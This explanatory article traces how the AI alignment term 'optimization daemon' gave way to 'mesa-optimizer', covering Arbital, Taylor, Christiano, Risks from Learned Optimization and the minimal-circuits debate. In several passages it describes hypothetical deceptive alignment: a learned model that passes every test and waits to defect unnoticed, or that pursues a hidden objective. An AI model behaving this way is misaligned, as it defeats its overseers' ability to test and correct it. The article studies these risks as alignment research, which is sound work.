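# From "optimization daemon" to "mesa-optimizer": how Risks from Learned Optimization renamed an AI alignment problem

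## What was an "optimization daemon"?

"Optimization daemon" (sometimes spelled "demon") is an older term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It refers to something that may arise when a process selects strongly for good performance and produces a thing with its own goals, which may differ from the standard used to select it. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people, who want many other things and who invented contraception. From about 2016, a small group of researchers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, used the word "daemon" when they asked whether a powerful AI could also end up with goals that differ from what it was selected for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*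 (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer, and "mesa-optimizer" later replaced the older term.

### Optimization, gradient descent and idealized search

To optimize is to look for the option that scores highest by some measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, describes most optimization as a variant of choosing a high-scoring option from a space X, where a function f scores each option. The ideal choice is x* = argmax f(x), the option with the highest score. For a route planner, the options are routes, and shorter travel times score higher. *Risks from Learned Optimization* later defined an optimizer as a system that carries out such a search internally, using an objective represented inside it.

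Modern AI systems are themselves the result of a search. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

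θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in each direction and η for the step size. After many steps, the network performs well. Nobody has written its internal procedure by hand, and the loss measures only its outputs, so the network may reach a good score through any procedure its weights can encode. One possible procedure is to search over options itself. *Mesa-Optimization*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to how evolution produced the human brain.

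Part of the early discussion of daemons concerned idealized searches with few or no limits on computation, and related only indirectly to neural networks. Theorists study such searches because many questions become simpler without those limits. The best-known example is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every possible computer program, discarding those whose output contradicts the data so far, and combining the predictions of the rest. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. No real computer can do this, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another output. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action by weighing all computable environments and taking the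 action with the highest expected reward.

### The Arbital article

The main reference for the term was an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that hosted much of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the entry to "probably in 2016", and Demski and Garrabrant credit Yudkowsky with noting the problem. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* claims that a dynamic system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, or even an intelligence. The new optimizer is then a "daemon" of the parent system that exerted the pressure. A daemon is a worse problem if it is powerful, if it is more powerful than its parent, or if its goals diverge from its parent's, but the definition requires none of these.

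In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection. Selection worked on DNA to build organisms that copied the DNA. In one lineage, selection was strong enough that the DNA came to specify a brain, which could choose actions by their consequences. Such brains spread because their goals at first correlated well with reproduction. Then brains began to create and share ideas, their capabilities grew very fast, and in the changed circumstances their goals no longer correlated reliably with reproduction. Arbital describes this as wonderful from a human standpoint, but says the fact that humans turned out more humane than natural selection is no reason to expect a humane product from an AI's optimization. It bases this on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

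In the second example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon emerges in that system and takes over the AGI. Its goal is to maximize something that had previously correlated with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. Nobody would have chosen this goal, but it survived the optimization because, for a time, it went along with something useful.

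Arbital then sets out four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever any kind of optimization pressure is at work:

1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people know this reliably. Arbital considered the weakness "seemingly true of all current systems", with a reservation about whether anyone knew it.
2. The thing under optimization is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the pressure. The example is a three-layer neural network without feedback loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
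3. The AI understands optimization and the daemon problem well enough to avoid creating mechanisms outside itself that reason.
4. The AI creates only such reasoning subagents as share all of its goals and safety properties. If the AI has a shutdown button and a limited task, every subagent must obey the same button and stick to the same task.

Arbital acknowledges a weakness in the third condition, which is that a rule excluding one type of daemon may steer the search to the nearest type the rule doesn't cover. The first condition specifies neither a measure of pressure nor a threshold, so nobody could know that a given system meets it. It also applies everywhere optimization occurs, so one overlooked subsystem would defeat it.

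The comparison with evolution was older than the term. On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent a message with the subject line '"friendly" humans?' to SL4, a mailing list on advanced technology and AI. Dai has since reprinted it in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. In it Dai asked "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" and pointed to societies whose fertility had fallen below replacement amid unprecedented wealth. Dai argued that parasitic memes, ideas that spread to their hosts' detriment, evolve too fast for genetic defences to keep up, and asked what builders of a "friendly higher-intelligence" could learn from the genes' catastrophe. Like Arbital, Dai put the break at the point where minds began to exchange ideas, but Dai blamed the memes, whereas Arbital's explanation was the brain's own goals. The LessWrong Wiki lists the message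 only as a similar idea, and Dai recalls that talk of "inner" and "outer" alignment at a later MIRI workshop seemed new.

### Daemons inside an ideal reasoner

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, used the word in a purely theoretical argument in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017), which by its own account mostly restates points made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns an agent, A, that wants a rocket to go to Neptune. A can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization, B, and ask B for a design. B may have reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but the design may also be treacherous. For instance, it may include robots programmed to pursue B's values once they arrive. If A believes that B is the better engineer, asking B looks like the way to get a successful rocket.

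Taylor found A's state of mind peculiar. B exists only as a computation that A is running, so it was unclear why A should learn more about rockets by thinking about B thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

In a toy model, a rocket design is a string of symbols, and it succeeds if its hash begins with 100 zeros. (A hash function scrambles any string into a number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the string.) Finding such a string by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts, more than a million trillion trillion, but checking one takes a single step. The first bit of the string marks whether the design is treacherous. A cares about treachery, but less than about success. B starts with working designs and A starts with none, so B gives A a treacherous one. A verifies the 100 zeros, sees from the first bit that the design is treacherous, and accepts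 it anyway because it has no other working design.

The problem arises only if B knows something A does not. If A could observe what B observes, A would ignore B and pick the best design on its own. And since A is simulating B, A should in principle be able to learn every logical fact that B learns. Taylor concluded that daemons looked like a symptom of imperfect reasoning. MIRI's logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running an internal market of traders, have a version of the problem, because some traders use facts that the market's probabilities do not yet reflect. Taylor thought the main way even an ideal agent could face the problem was that simulating minds with values unlike its own might be the most efficient way to work out certain facts unrelated to those minds. A commenter added that, in practice, extracting everything a subprocess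 knows might conflict with running efficiently.

Twelve days later, Taylor partly withdrew the conclusion in a follow-up post, writing that the claim about ideal agents holds in some cases but probably fails in general. Maximally efficient agents would probably have daemons and spend part of their resources on an "anti-daemon immune system". Taylor pictured a tree with the main goal at the top and layers of subagents with subgoals beneath it, where the goal could become corrupted at each level. Taylor still expected that at least one defence is compatible with full efficiency. A daemon that seizes the system has subagents too, so it needs its own defences or will fall to other daemons. Unless it is "daemons all the way down", the sequence ends with an agent whose defences work. Taylor compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale fails to gather food and would need protection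 against further cancers, so cancer puts whales at no special disadvantage against other creatures that live as whales do.

Taylor called the argument informal. It implies that a safety margin above the efficient minimum could take a great deal of extra resources, because if every level of a deep hierarchy devotes 10% more resources to security, the total rises by far more than 10%. One reader doubted the premise because low-level systems of the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to attempt a takeover.

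### Daemons in prediction

In May 2018 Christiano, then at OpenAI, applied the word to a setting closer to machine learning. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. It begins with a search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past. The search may find a plain predictor or a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on its own goals. The consequentialist predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Since both have predicted well, their past records can't be used to distinguish them. Under different conditions, the consequentialist may lose its reason to be accurate and issue whatever "predictions" serve its goals at the user's expense.

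Christiano did not know whether daemons were a real problem in practice, and thought this uncertainty was already a concern for anyone who wanted a strong argument for safety. He was "pretty convinced" that they are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and gave "too much compute" as the intuitive cause. Solomonoff induction penalizes a program for its length but not its running time, so a short program that spends a very long time simulating a world full of scheming inhabitants gets the same prior weight as a fast program of the same length. He suspected that realistic learning procedures had the problem "in a different shape", and thought it could probably be patched.

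Wei Dai picked up the remark about shape in the comments. Evolution seemed to suffer from too little computation. A human with the bare goal of maximizing genetic fitness could not have worked out how to achieve it, so selection supplied goals that had served fitness in the ancestral environment, such as eating tasty food and making friends. Christiano agreed, and split the concept in two. Let X be whatever the outer process selects for:

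- An *upstream daemon* directly optimizes something that leads to X in the training environment. People who seek food and friends, and have children as a result, are upstream daemons of natural selection.
- A *downstream daemon* optimizes something that X leads to, and pursues X as a means. A predictor that is accurate because accuracy keeps it in use is a downstream daemon.

Upstream and downstream daemons call for different countermeasures. Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely, and much easier to handle because developers can test the system in a broader range of situations to find where its goal differs from theirs. A downstream daemon has a motive to pass every such test and wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Dai observed that Arbital discussed only the upstream type. Christiano replied that people at MIRI usually described daemons as starting upstream and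 becoming downstream as they improved, and that without that second step he found it hard to see why wider testing would not help. Another commenter objected that this made it sound as though the daemon's goal changed, when the goal could stay fixed while its pursuit drifted away from X. Christiano was unsure that anyone could separate the two types cleanly.

### One word for several things

By the end of 2018 "daemon" had at least three meanings. Humans are daemons in the sense that natural selection produced them, though they didn't take control from anything when they began pursuing their own goals. The RAM daemon is a subprocess that seizes the system running it. Taylor's alien civilization is an agent simulated inside a reasoner, which consults it deliberately and can be harmed only through its advice. A remedy for one kind of daemon won't necessarily work on the others. Reducing optimization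 pressure, the first of Arbital's conditions, might keep a training process from producing a daemon, but it has little bearing on an agent that simulates aliens because it wants their opinion. Christiano listed "understanding what we are talking about" as the first and most serious difficulty in his own problem, and expected work on the problem to produce better concepts.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* treated the same worry as part of "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another. It covered both subagents that an agent creates on purpose, such as one assigned only to make money, and those that a search over a rich enough space turns up by accident. The current text calls the accidental ones "mesa-optimizers", but the earlier wording was "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", according to the change notes, *Updates and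 additions to "Embedded Agency"*. The text came out in 2018 and the paper version in February 2019, four months before *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Garrabrant co-wrote, introduced "mesa-optimizer". Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page.

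## Why did the authors replace the word, and where does "mesa" come from?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the new name, first appeared as a sequence of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, beginning on 31 May. The paper version followed on 5 June on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally, and Scott Garrabrant was the fifth author. Garrabrant had used the older word in *Embedded Agency*, and the five thanked Christiano and Demski, who had used it too.

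Risks from Learned Optimization makes its whole case for the change in two sentences of a footnote. Hubinger and colleagues write that earlier work had often centred on optimization daemons, "a framework that we believe is potentially misleading and hope to supplant". They add that the term came from discussions about humans and evolution and so "carries anthropomorphic connotations", meaning that it encourages people to picture a machine as a kind of person. They don't explain what is misleading about the framework, and it is unclear whether the anthropomorphism is the misleading part or a separate complaint. Other passages in the paper and the authors' replies to readers suggest an answer, but any link between these and the footnote is an inference.

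### A whole model, not a part of one

The best clue to why Hubinger and colleagues replaced the word is a passage headed "Possible misunderstanding", where they say that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean "subsystem" or "subagent". In deep learning, a mesa-optimizer is a neural network that carries out some optimization process, "and not some emergent subagent inside that neural network".

Suppose that someone trains a network to plan delivery routes, and it becomes a mesa-optimizer. The network as a whole compares possible routes, scores them and outputs the best one. No small agent with its own agenda hides among the weights, waiting to take control. The danger is that the network might score routes by the wrong criterion, such as favouring those with few traffic lights because they happened to be the fast ones in the training data.

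The imagery in the older Arbital article fits the hidden agent better. In its RAM example, an "erupting daemon" takes over an AGI from within, so anyone who starts from that example will look for a hostile agent inside a larger mind. Arbital's definition is less specific. Heavy pressure on a system "crystallizes it into an optimizer", so the system itself becomes the daemon. By that definition, a whole neural network could be a daemon of gradient descent, which is very nearly what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-optimizer.

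*Risks from Learned Optimization* also generally treats the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent, although it notes that some of its points still apply to such an agent. By contrast, two of Arbital's four conditions assume a parent agent intelligent enough to avoid daemons or to create only safe subagents. Gradient descent can't understand or decide anything, so neither condition gives much help to a developer who worries about what ordinary training will produce.

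One forum reader wrote that a network running an optimization process sounded just like an emergent subagent. Hubinger replied that a mesa-optimizer isn't "sub" in any very meaningful sense, because it is the entire trained model. The model is also not a component of the gradient descent that produces it. Hubinger added that many people who hear "emergent subagents" imagine part of the model turning into an agent, and correctly conclude that this is very unlikely, since it's unclear why it would help the model score well. A model that searches for good answers has an obvious advantage. Another reader disputed "very unlikely" and suggested that subagents could also emerge in something like an evolutionary landscape, but did not explain why gradient descent would favour them.

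This exchange suggests what "potentially misleading" most likely meant. People who pictured an agent suddenly appearing inside a network could dismiss the whole problem for a good reason that didn't apply to the actual concern.

The authors had already seen this happen with "inner optimizer", a name they had earlier used for the same concept and then retired. Hubinger recalled that the phrase "pretty consistently" led readers to think of multiple emergent subsystems, and that "mesa-optimizer" had caused this confusion much less often. This is an impression from conversations, and nobody seems to have counted cases. Still, "inner optimizer" produced the same mistake without mentioning demons, which suggests that the authors worried more about readers picturing an agent within an agent than about the word "daemon".

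### The trouble with the human example

Hubinger and colleagues object to the anthropomorphic connotations of "optimization daemon", which they trace to the discussions of humans and evolution in which the term arose. The word itself would have given them a stronger argument, since a daemon is a spirit with a will of its own. The origin of a term doesn't settle what later readers take from it, and Risks from Learned Optimization also uses the example of humans and evolution.

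*Risks from Learned Optimization* reuses Arbital's evolution example, with evolution as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. It adds that most other organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics that evolution has selected. Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, so humans can do things that are entirely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers.

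Risks from Learned Optimization relies less on the example of evolution than Arbital does. Arbital begins with natural selection as the "classic example" and then generalizes from it. Hubinger and colleagues first define their terms for machine learning, then use evolution to illustrate them in another domain. They don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and present it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". The human case shows that a selection process can produce an optimizer whose goal differs from the standard of selection, but it can't show how often this happens or whether gradient descent will do the same.

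Hubinger repeated the caution in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, said he spends much of his time on something like autopilot, jumping at a loud noise or following his calendar, and asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger warned that it is "easy to go astray" by thinking too much about this example, because humans are not machine learning models. Searching over every possible action before each movement would take far too much computation. People may instead rely on heuristics, and use search and planning to revise them or to choose long-term strategies. Hubinger concluded that humans are mesa-optimizers "of a form", but "relatively non-central" ones. He considered them worth thinking about because they were the only known case in which such a process had produced a highly intelligent system.

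Mikulik gave another reason to be careful with the human example in a forum comment, calling humans "fairly weird" because evolution selected them for an objective that developers are unlikely to choose for an AI. The new framework's definitions no longer depend on humans, but both authors still needed the example because in 2021 humans were the only real case of a highly capable mesa-optimizer.

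### From self-help to machine learning

The prefix "mesa" reached AI alignment from neuro-linguistic programming, a set of techniques for communication and personal change. (It is unrelated to natural language processing, the branch of AI with the same initials.) Joe Cheal wrote an article in that field asking what the opposite of "meta" was. Cheal found none defined in any philosophical system and proposed one. Cheal looked for a Greek word meaning "into, in, inside or within" and settled on "mesa". To "go mesa" would be to go inside something for more specific detail. Cheal also wrote of a "mesa-state", a "mesa-process" and a "mesa quest". According to *Joe Cheal*, a profile published by ANLP, an association for the field, Cheal has worked in management and organisational development since 1993 and edits the association's publication *Acuity*.

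Hubinger and colleagues cite Cheal's proposal in a footnote but use the word differently. Cheal uses "mesa" for the inward direction, towards detail, while Hubinger and colleagues write that "meta is Greek for above, mesa is Greek for below". Hubinger gave the same translation on AXRP. When a forum reader asked why the authors had chosen the prefix, Hubinger combined the two meanings, replying that the Greek word means "into/inside/within" and that mesa-optimization is "one level below" because meta-optimization is one level above.

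Readers who knew some Greek objected. One wrote that "meta" is closer to "after" and "mesa" to "within", and that the Greek for above and below would be *ano* and *kato*, as in "anode" and "cathode". Gordon Seidoh Worley, another forum member, doubted that any Greek speaker would call the two words opposites, since both can mean "in the middle" or "in the midst". Worley said that "meta" came to suggest greater abstraction only in English, through "metaphysics", which at first meant the subjects that came after physics. Worley thought "outer" and "inner" optimizer were arguably better names, and later suggested "ekta optimizer" as a partner for "mesa optimizer".

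Hubinger conceded that the justification was "somewhat sketchy" and proposed treating "mesa" as a new English word. Mikulik called the confusion over the Greek unfortunate and was "quite dissatisfied" with both halves of "mesa-optimiser", even though the authors had spent a lot of time on the terminology. The forum introduction now translates "meta" and "mesa" as "after" and "within", while the paper still uses "above" and "below".

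If "mesa" means "within", then "mesa-optimizer" is close to a translation of "inner optimizer", the name that the authors had given up. Its advantage was that most readers didn't know what "mesa" meant, so the word couldn't suggest a small agent inside the network. Worley agreed that jargon from a foreign language can keep out unwanted associations. The drawback is that somebody always has to explain it. One forum user had assumed that the name referred to steep-sided hills like those in the Road Runner cartoons. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander for general readers, explains that to "go mesa" is to go one level down. It jokes that nobody has ever used the expression, though Cheal had used it in the article that *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites.

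### How mesa-optimization differs from meta-optimization

The contrast with "meta" is useful whatever the Greek means, because machine learning already had meta-optimization. The base optimizer, usually gradient descent, is the middle of three levels. A meta-optimizer, one level up, searches for a good base optimizer. For example, it might train a network with each of several step sizes for gradient descent and keep the step size that gives the lowest loss. A mesa-optimizer, one level down, is a model that the base optimizer produces and that itself performs optimization.

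Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization also differ in purpose. In meta-optimization, the task is itself optimization, so the programmers produce an optimizer on purpose. Mesa-optimization can occur with any task. For example, a network trained to find its way through mazes may come to search through possible paths because searching helps it reach the exit. Its programmers may not have intended to create this second optimizer or know that it exists.

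The machinery can be the same in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues cite one study, by Andrychowicz and others, both for the idea of a meta-learning system that tunes gradient descent and as evidence that recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step, can learn optimization algorithms. On AXRP, Hubinger named another borderline system, RL squared, as the existing work closest to mesa-optimization. In that project, OpenAI researchers trained a network in many different environments until it could work out by trial and error what each new one rewarded. Because they intended the network to learn, even this example is close to meta-optimization. Hubinger also said that nobody could tell whether the network was really searching, because they lacked the tools to look inside it.

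"Meta" and "mesa" are relative terms, like "above" and "below". When a model is an optimizer, gradient descent is "meta" to it, and Hubinger gave this relationship as the reason for choosing "mesa" over "sub". In principle, there could be more levels below a mesa-optimizer. Filan asked whether someone who plans to play a game of Go, and then plans the moves, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person probably uses the same mental machinery for both. For there to be another level, the mind would have to search through possible optimizers and select one.

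## What did the new definitions change?

Along with the new name, Hubinger and colleagues supplied a glossary of more than twenty terms. Most of them depend on the definition of an optimizer as a system whose internal search is guided by an explicitly represented objective. Arbital had described systems becoming optimizers but gave no test for when this had happened.

### What counts as an optimizer

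Under the new definition, a bottle cap is optimized but is not an optimizer. It holds water in the bottle very well only because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would. The cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most neural networks that classify images aren't optimizers either. Training gives them a low error rate, but they generally don't get their answers by searching.

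TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and error from rewards), meets the new definition of an optimizer. To judge an action, its network predicts the states that different sequences of actions would lead to, and compares them. TreeQN's designers built in this tree search, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network without it might learn something similar, which would make that network a mesa-optimizer.

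### Three objectives in one maze

Suppose programmers train an agent to find its way through mazes, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The base objective, which the programmers wrote, gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. But an agent that gives itself 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would do equally well in training. Its criterion for choosing what to do, "reach something red", is its mesa-objective, which nobody wrote.

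The agent could then be put in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it reliably walks to the blue doors, it is robustly aligned. If it reliably walks to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective matched the base objective only on the training data. It might also get lost, but Hubinger and colleagues worry more about an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective.

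The third term, *behavioral objective*, refers to what a system appears to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working backwards from behaviour to a reward. Arguably everything has one. A bottle cap, for instance, perfectly optimizes the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the more interesting example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level. They clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they ran mostly on heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective.

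Training can't easily close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective because it selects on behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first line describes training, which picks the weights θ whose policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation) scores highest on the base objective. The second line describes the model, which, given those weights, adopts the policy that scores highest on its own objective. Training never compares the two objectives directly.

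In one of the paper's examples, the training environment has a lamp that turns on only when a button is pressed, and always ten seconds later. The base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent whose objective is button presses and an agent whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes only after the delay, so the data shows that it must come from the lamp. But selection on behaviour can't separate the two agents, because they behave identically.

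### Two gaps instead of one creature

These objectives let Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. If the programmers wanted an agent that leaves the maze, rewarding it for touching any door might be an outer failure. If the agent learns to seek red things, that is an inner failure, even if the reward is perfect.

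Arbital had described the second gap without naming it, warning against optimization that "breaks goal alignment with the previous system". But "daemon" also covered optimizers that shared their parent's goals, so the word couldn't name the problem. "Mesa-optimizer" is equally neutral about goals, but it came with a separate term for the mismatch, the "inner alignment problem". A wiki entry, *Inner Alignment*, credits the 2019 paper with first defining the term. Hubinger still used it years later in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which argues that developers have now encountered the inner alignment problem but not yet the reasons to expect it to be hard.

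The new terms also covered Christiano's distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. Suppose a robot is trained to clean floors, but its objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. Clean floors are a by-product, so Hubinger and colleagues call the robot *side-effect aligned*. Once it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again, it will. This is Christiano's upstream daemon. A robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner is *instrumentally aligned*, because it cleans the floor to get dust. It behaves well until it finds a better source, such as the soil in a potted plant. This matches the downstream daemon, although the robot is far less dangerous than Christiano's predictor, which performs well in order to stay in use. Hubinger and colleagues treat the predictor's case separately, as *deceptive alignment*.

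### Why look inside the system?

A test based on behaviour could also have ruled out the bottle cap. Filan, who had come up with the bottle cap example in 2018, asked Hubinger on AXRP why the paper hadn't used such a test. Filan pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about what happens inside a network.

Hubinger agreed with both points, but argued that a network that searches and one that relies on a collection of heuristics may behave identically on the training data and very differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some kinds of solution, such as simpler ones, over others that score equally well. To estimate whether a bias towards simplicity favours optimizers, one has to know how simple an optimizer is. That requires a description of its internal workings,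 so "well described as an optimizer" is too loose a definition.

The argument gives theorists a good reason to prefer the internal definition, but that definition is hard to apply. Filan illustrated this with a badly written maze program. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and its variable "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, though its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger replied that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that a tool that revealed only the labels would mislead its user. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had "no idea", but guessed that most networks in 2021 were not.

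The definition also faces an objection in principle. A lookup table that listed a searching program's move for every chess position would play the same games as the program. It would do the same harm if the program's goal were harmful, yet it wouldn't be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, writing that a model which learns the output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. The objection matters little in practice, because chess has far too many positions to list and a table has no output for an input it doesn't contain, so a network of limited size has to compute its answers somehow.

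Systems between a table and a search are harder to dismiss. A large collection of heuristics might push the world steadily in one direction without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they ultimately fear optimization towards a "coherent but unsafe objective", and that they assume search is enough to produce such optimization. They consider the assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it isn't necessary, some dangerous systems fall outside the definition.

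### From pressure to conditions

Arbital's first safeguard was to keep optimization pressure too weak to create daemons, and some other early work concerned idealized search. Hubinger and colleagues instead ask which tasks and training methods make a mesa-optimizer likely. They also measure optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the space of options, so ten bits narrow it to about a thousandth.

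This power can be spent in two places. The base optimizer can spend it during training, by tuning the model's ready-made responses, or the model can spend it when it runs, by searching for a good action. A toy model in the paper shows when the second is worthwhile. Suppose that an environment contains N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a model that can apply x bits of search of its own. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and the N situations have to share them. They don't have to share the search, because the model can direct all x bits at whichever situation it is in. The best amount of search is then

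x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. With P = 400 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², the results are as follows:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Training bits spent on search | Tuning bits per situation | Total bits per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 199.5 | 200.5 | 200 |
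| 20 | 10 | 100 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 400 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

With two situations, search adds almost nothing. With a hundred, tuning alone would provide only 4 bits for each, so the whole budget goes into search. The best x in this example is N/2, as long as that fits within the base optimizer's budget. For N = 100, the 50 bits of search would require a budget of 2,500, so x stops at 20, where the actual budget runs out.

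The formula shows how far the question had moved from Arbital's. P has no effect on x* unless the base optimizer runs out of optimization power. With 20 situations, the best amount of search is 10 bits whether P is 400 or 4 million. Weak pressure can still prevent a powerful mesa-optimizer, because the base optimizer has too little optimization power to build one, but in this model stronger pressure doesn't create one unless the environment is also diverse.

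Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable simplifications. They admit that N is vague, since two mazes may count as one situation or two depending on the level of detail, and that a real system's search is limited by the computation available when it runs. They also assume that the effort needed to build a searcher hardly depends on the environment. This assumption seems the weakest, because a system has to predict what its actions will do to search well, and learning to predict a chess game differs from learning to predict a city.

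*Risks from Learned Optimization* also considers conditions other than task diversity that could affect whether a model learns to search. A training method that favours short descriptions may favour search even when there is just one maze, because a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favours good heuristics that the base optimizer has worked out in advance. Memory makes search easier, because the model can store intermediate results. Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search algorithm in small steps that mostly improve performance, but half a search algorithm may be useless. Most of these claims are hypotheses, but they concern things that developers can change, such as the range of tasks or the design of the network.

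### Are minimal circuits safe?

Christiano's *Open question* had already examined the effect of a penalty on computation, and researchers went on to ask about it in three vocabularies. In 2018, the question was whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Christiano suspected that it can't. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. During selection the answer is always yes, so a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well.

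This intuition is difficult to prove. The natural approach is to show how to turn a daemon into a smaller circuit, but a daemon's reasoning might be as scrambled as an encrypted message, and then no efficient procedure could find the part to cut. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity as well as speed.

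In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues cited Christiano's post for the "speculative conjecture" that no minimal circuit, whether minimal in size or in depth (the longest chain of gates between input and output), can be a mesa-optimizer. Replacing "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" made the claim much stronger. Christiano's intuition was that a smaller circuit could leave out needless scheming. But a mesa-optimizer may pursue the intended objective, and its search may be how it solves the problem.

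Three months later, Hubinger (2019) changed the noun again. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* asked only about circuits that generalize in a harmful way, and concluded that some minimal circuits probably do. Hubinger starts with a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples", and finds it plausible that the fastest way to handle all of them is to do some machine learning, by searching for a good model and then running it. He also assumes that for at least one task, this search turns up a deceptive model. He then combines the tasks into a single large task that presents one of them at random. A circuit's score on the large task is its average score on the small ones, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same in both cases. That circuit therefore also searches for models, and on the task where the search turns up a deceptive model, it runs that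 model.

Hubinger exploits the fact that a fast search doesn't necessarily find fast models. Selection has removed needless computation from the circuit, but not from the models it finds. If the first premise holds, it also refutes the June conjecture, since a minimal circuit that searches through models is an optimizer by the paper's own definition.

The main objection was to that premise. One reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right one built in. The reader argued that people need machine learning because they can't write the direct program, but that a direct program would be faster, and the pressure that removes deception should also remove search. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, building in the answers would take too large a circuit. For instance, it is hard to beat something like gradient descent for finding the lowest point of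 any convex (bowl-shaped) function. The reader accepted that a table of answers would fail there, but still suspected that good heuristics would beat learning. Another reader noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other trait. Hubinger agreed that it could be made more general, and said that the story about search was there to make the assumptions believable. The proof itself is simple, so the strength of the result depends on the two premises.

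Christiano later judged the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to the 2018 question, but he didn't give up on penalizing computation. The deception in Hubinger's example comes from the search inside the circuit, so the outer search for small circuits might not be the problem. If that outer search is safe, developers could try to train models to penalize computation in any searches they run themselves. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work at every level, but plausible enough that the counterexample shouldn't discourage people from trying.

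## How did the older word fade, and how has the newer one fared?

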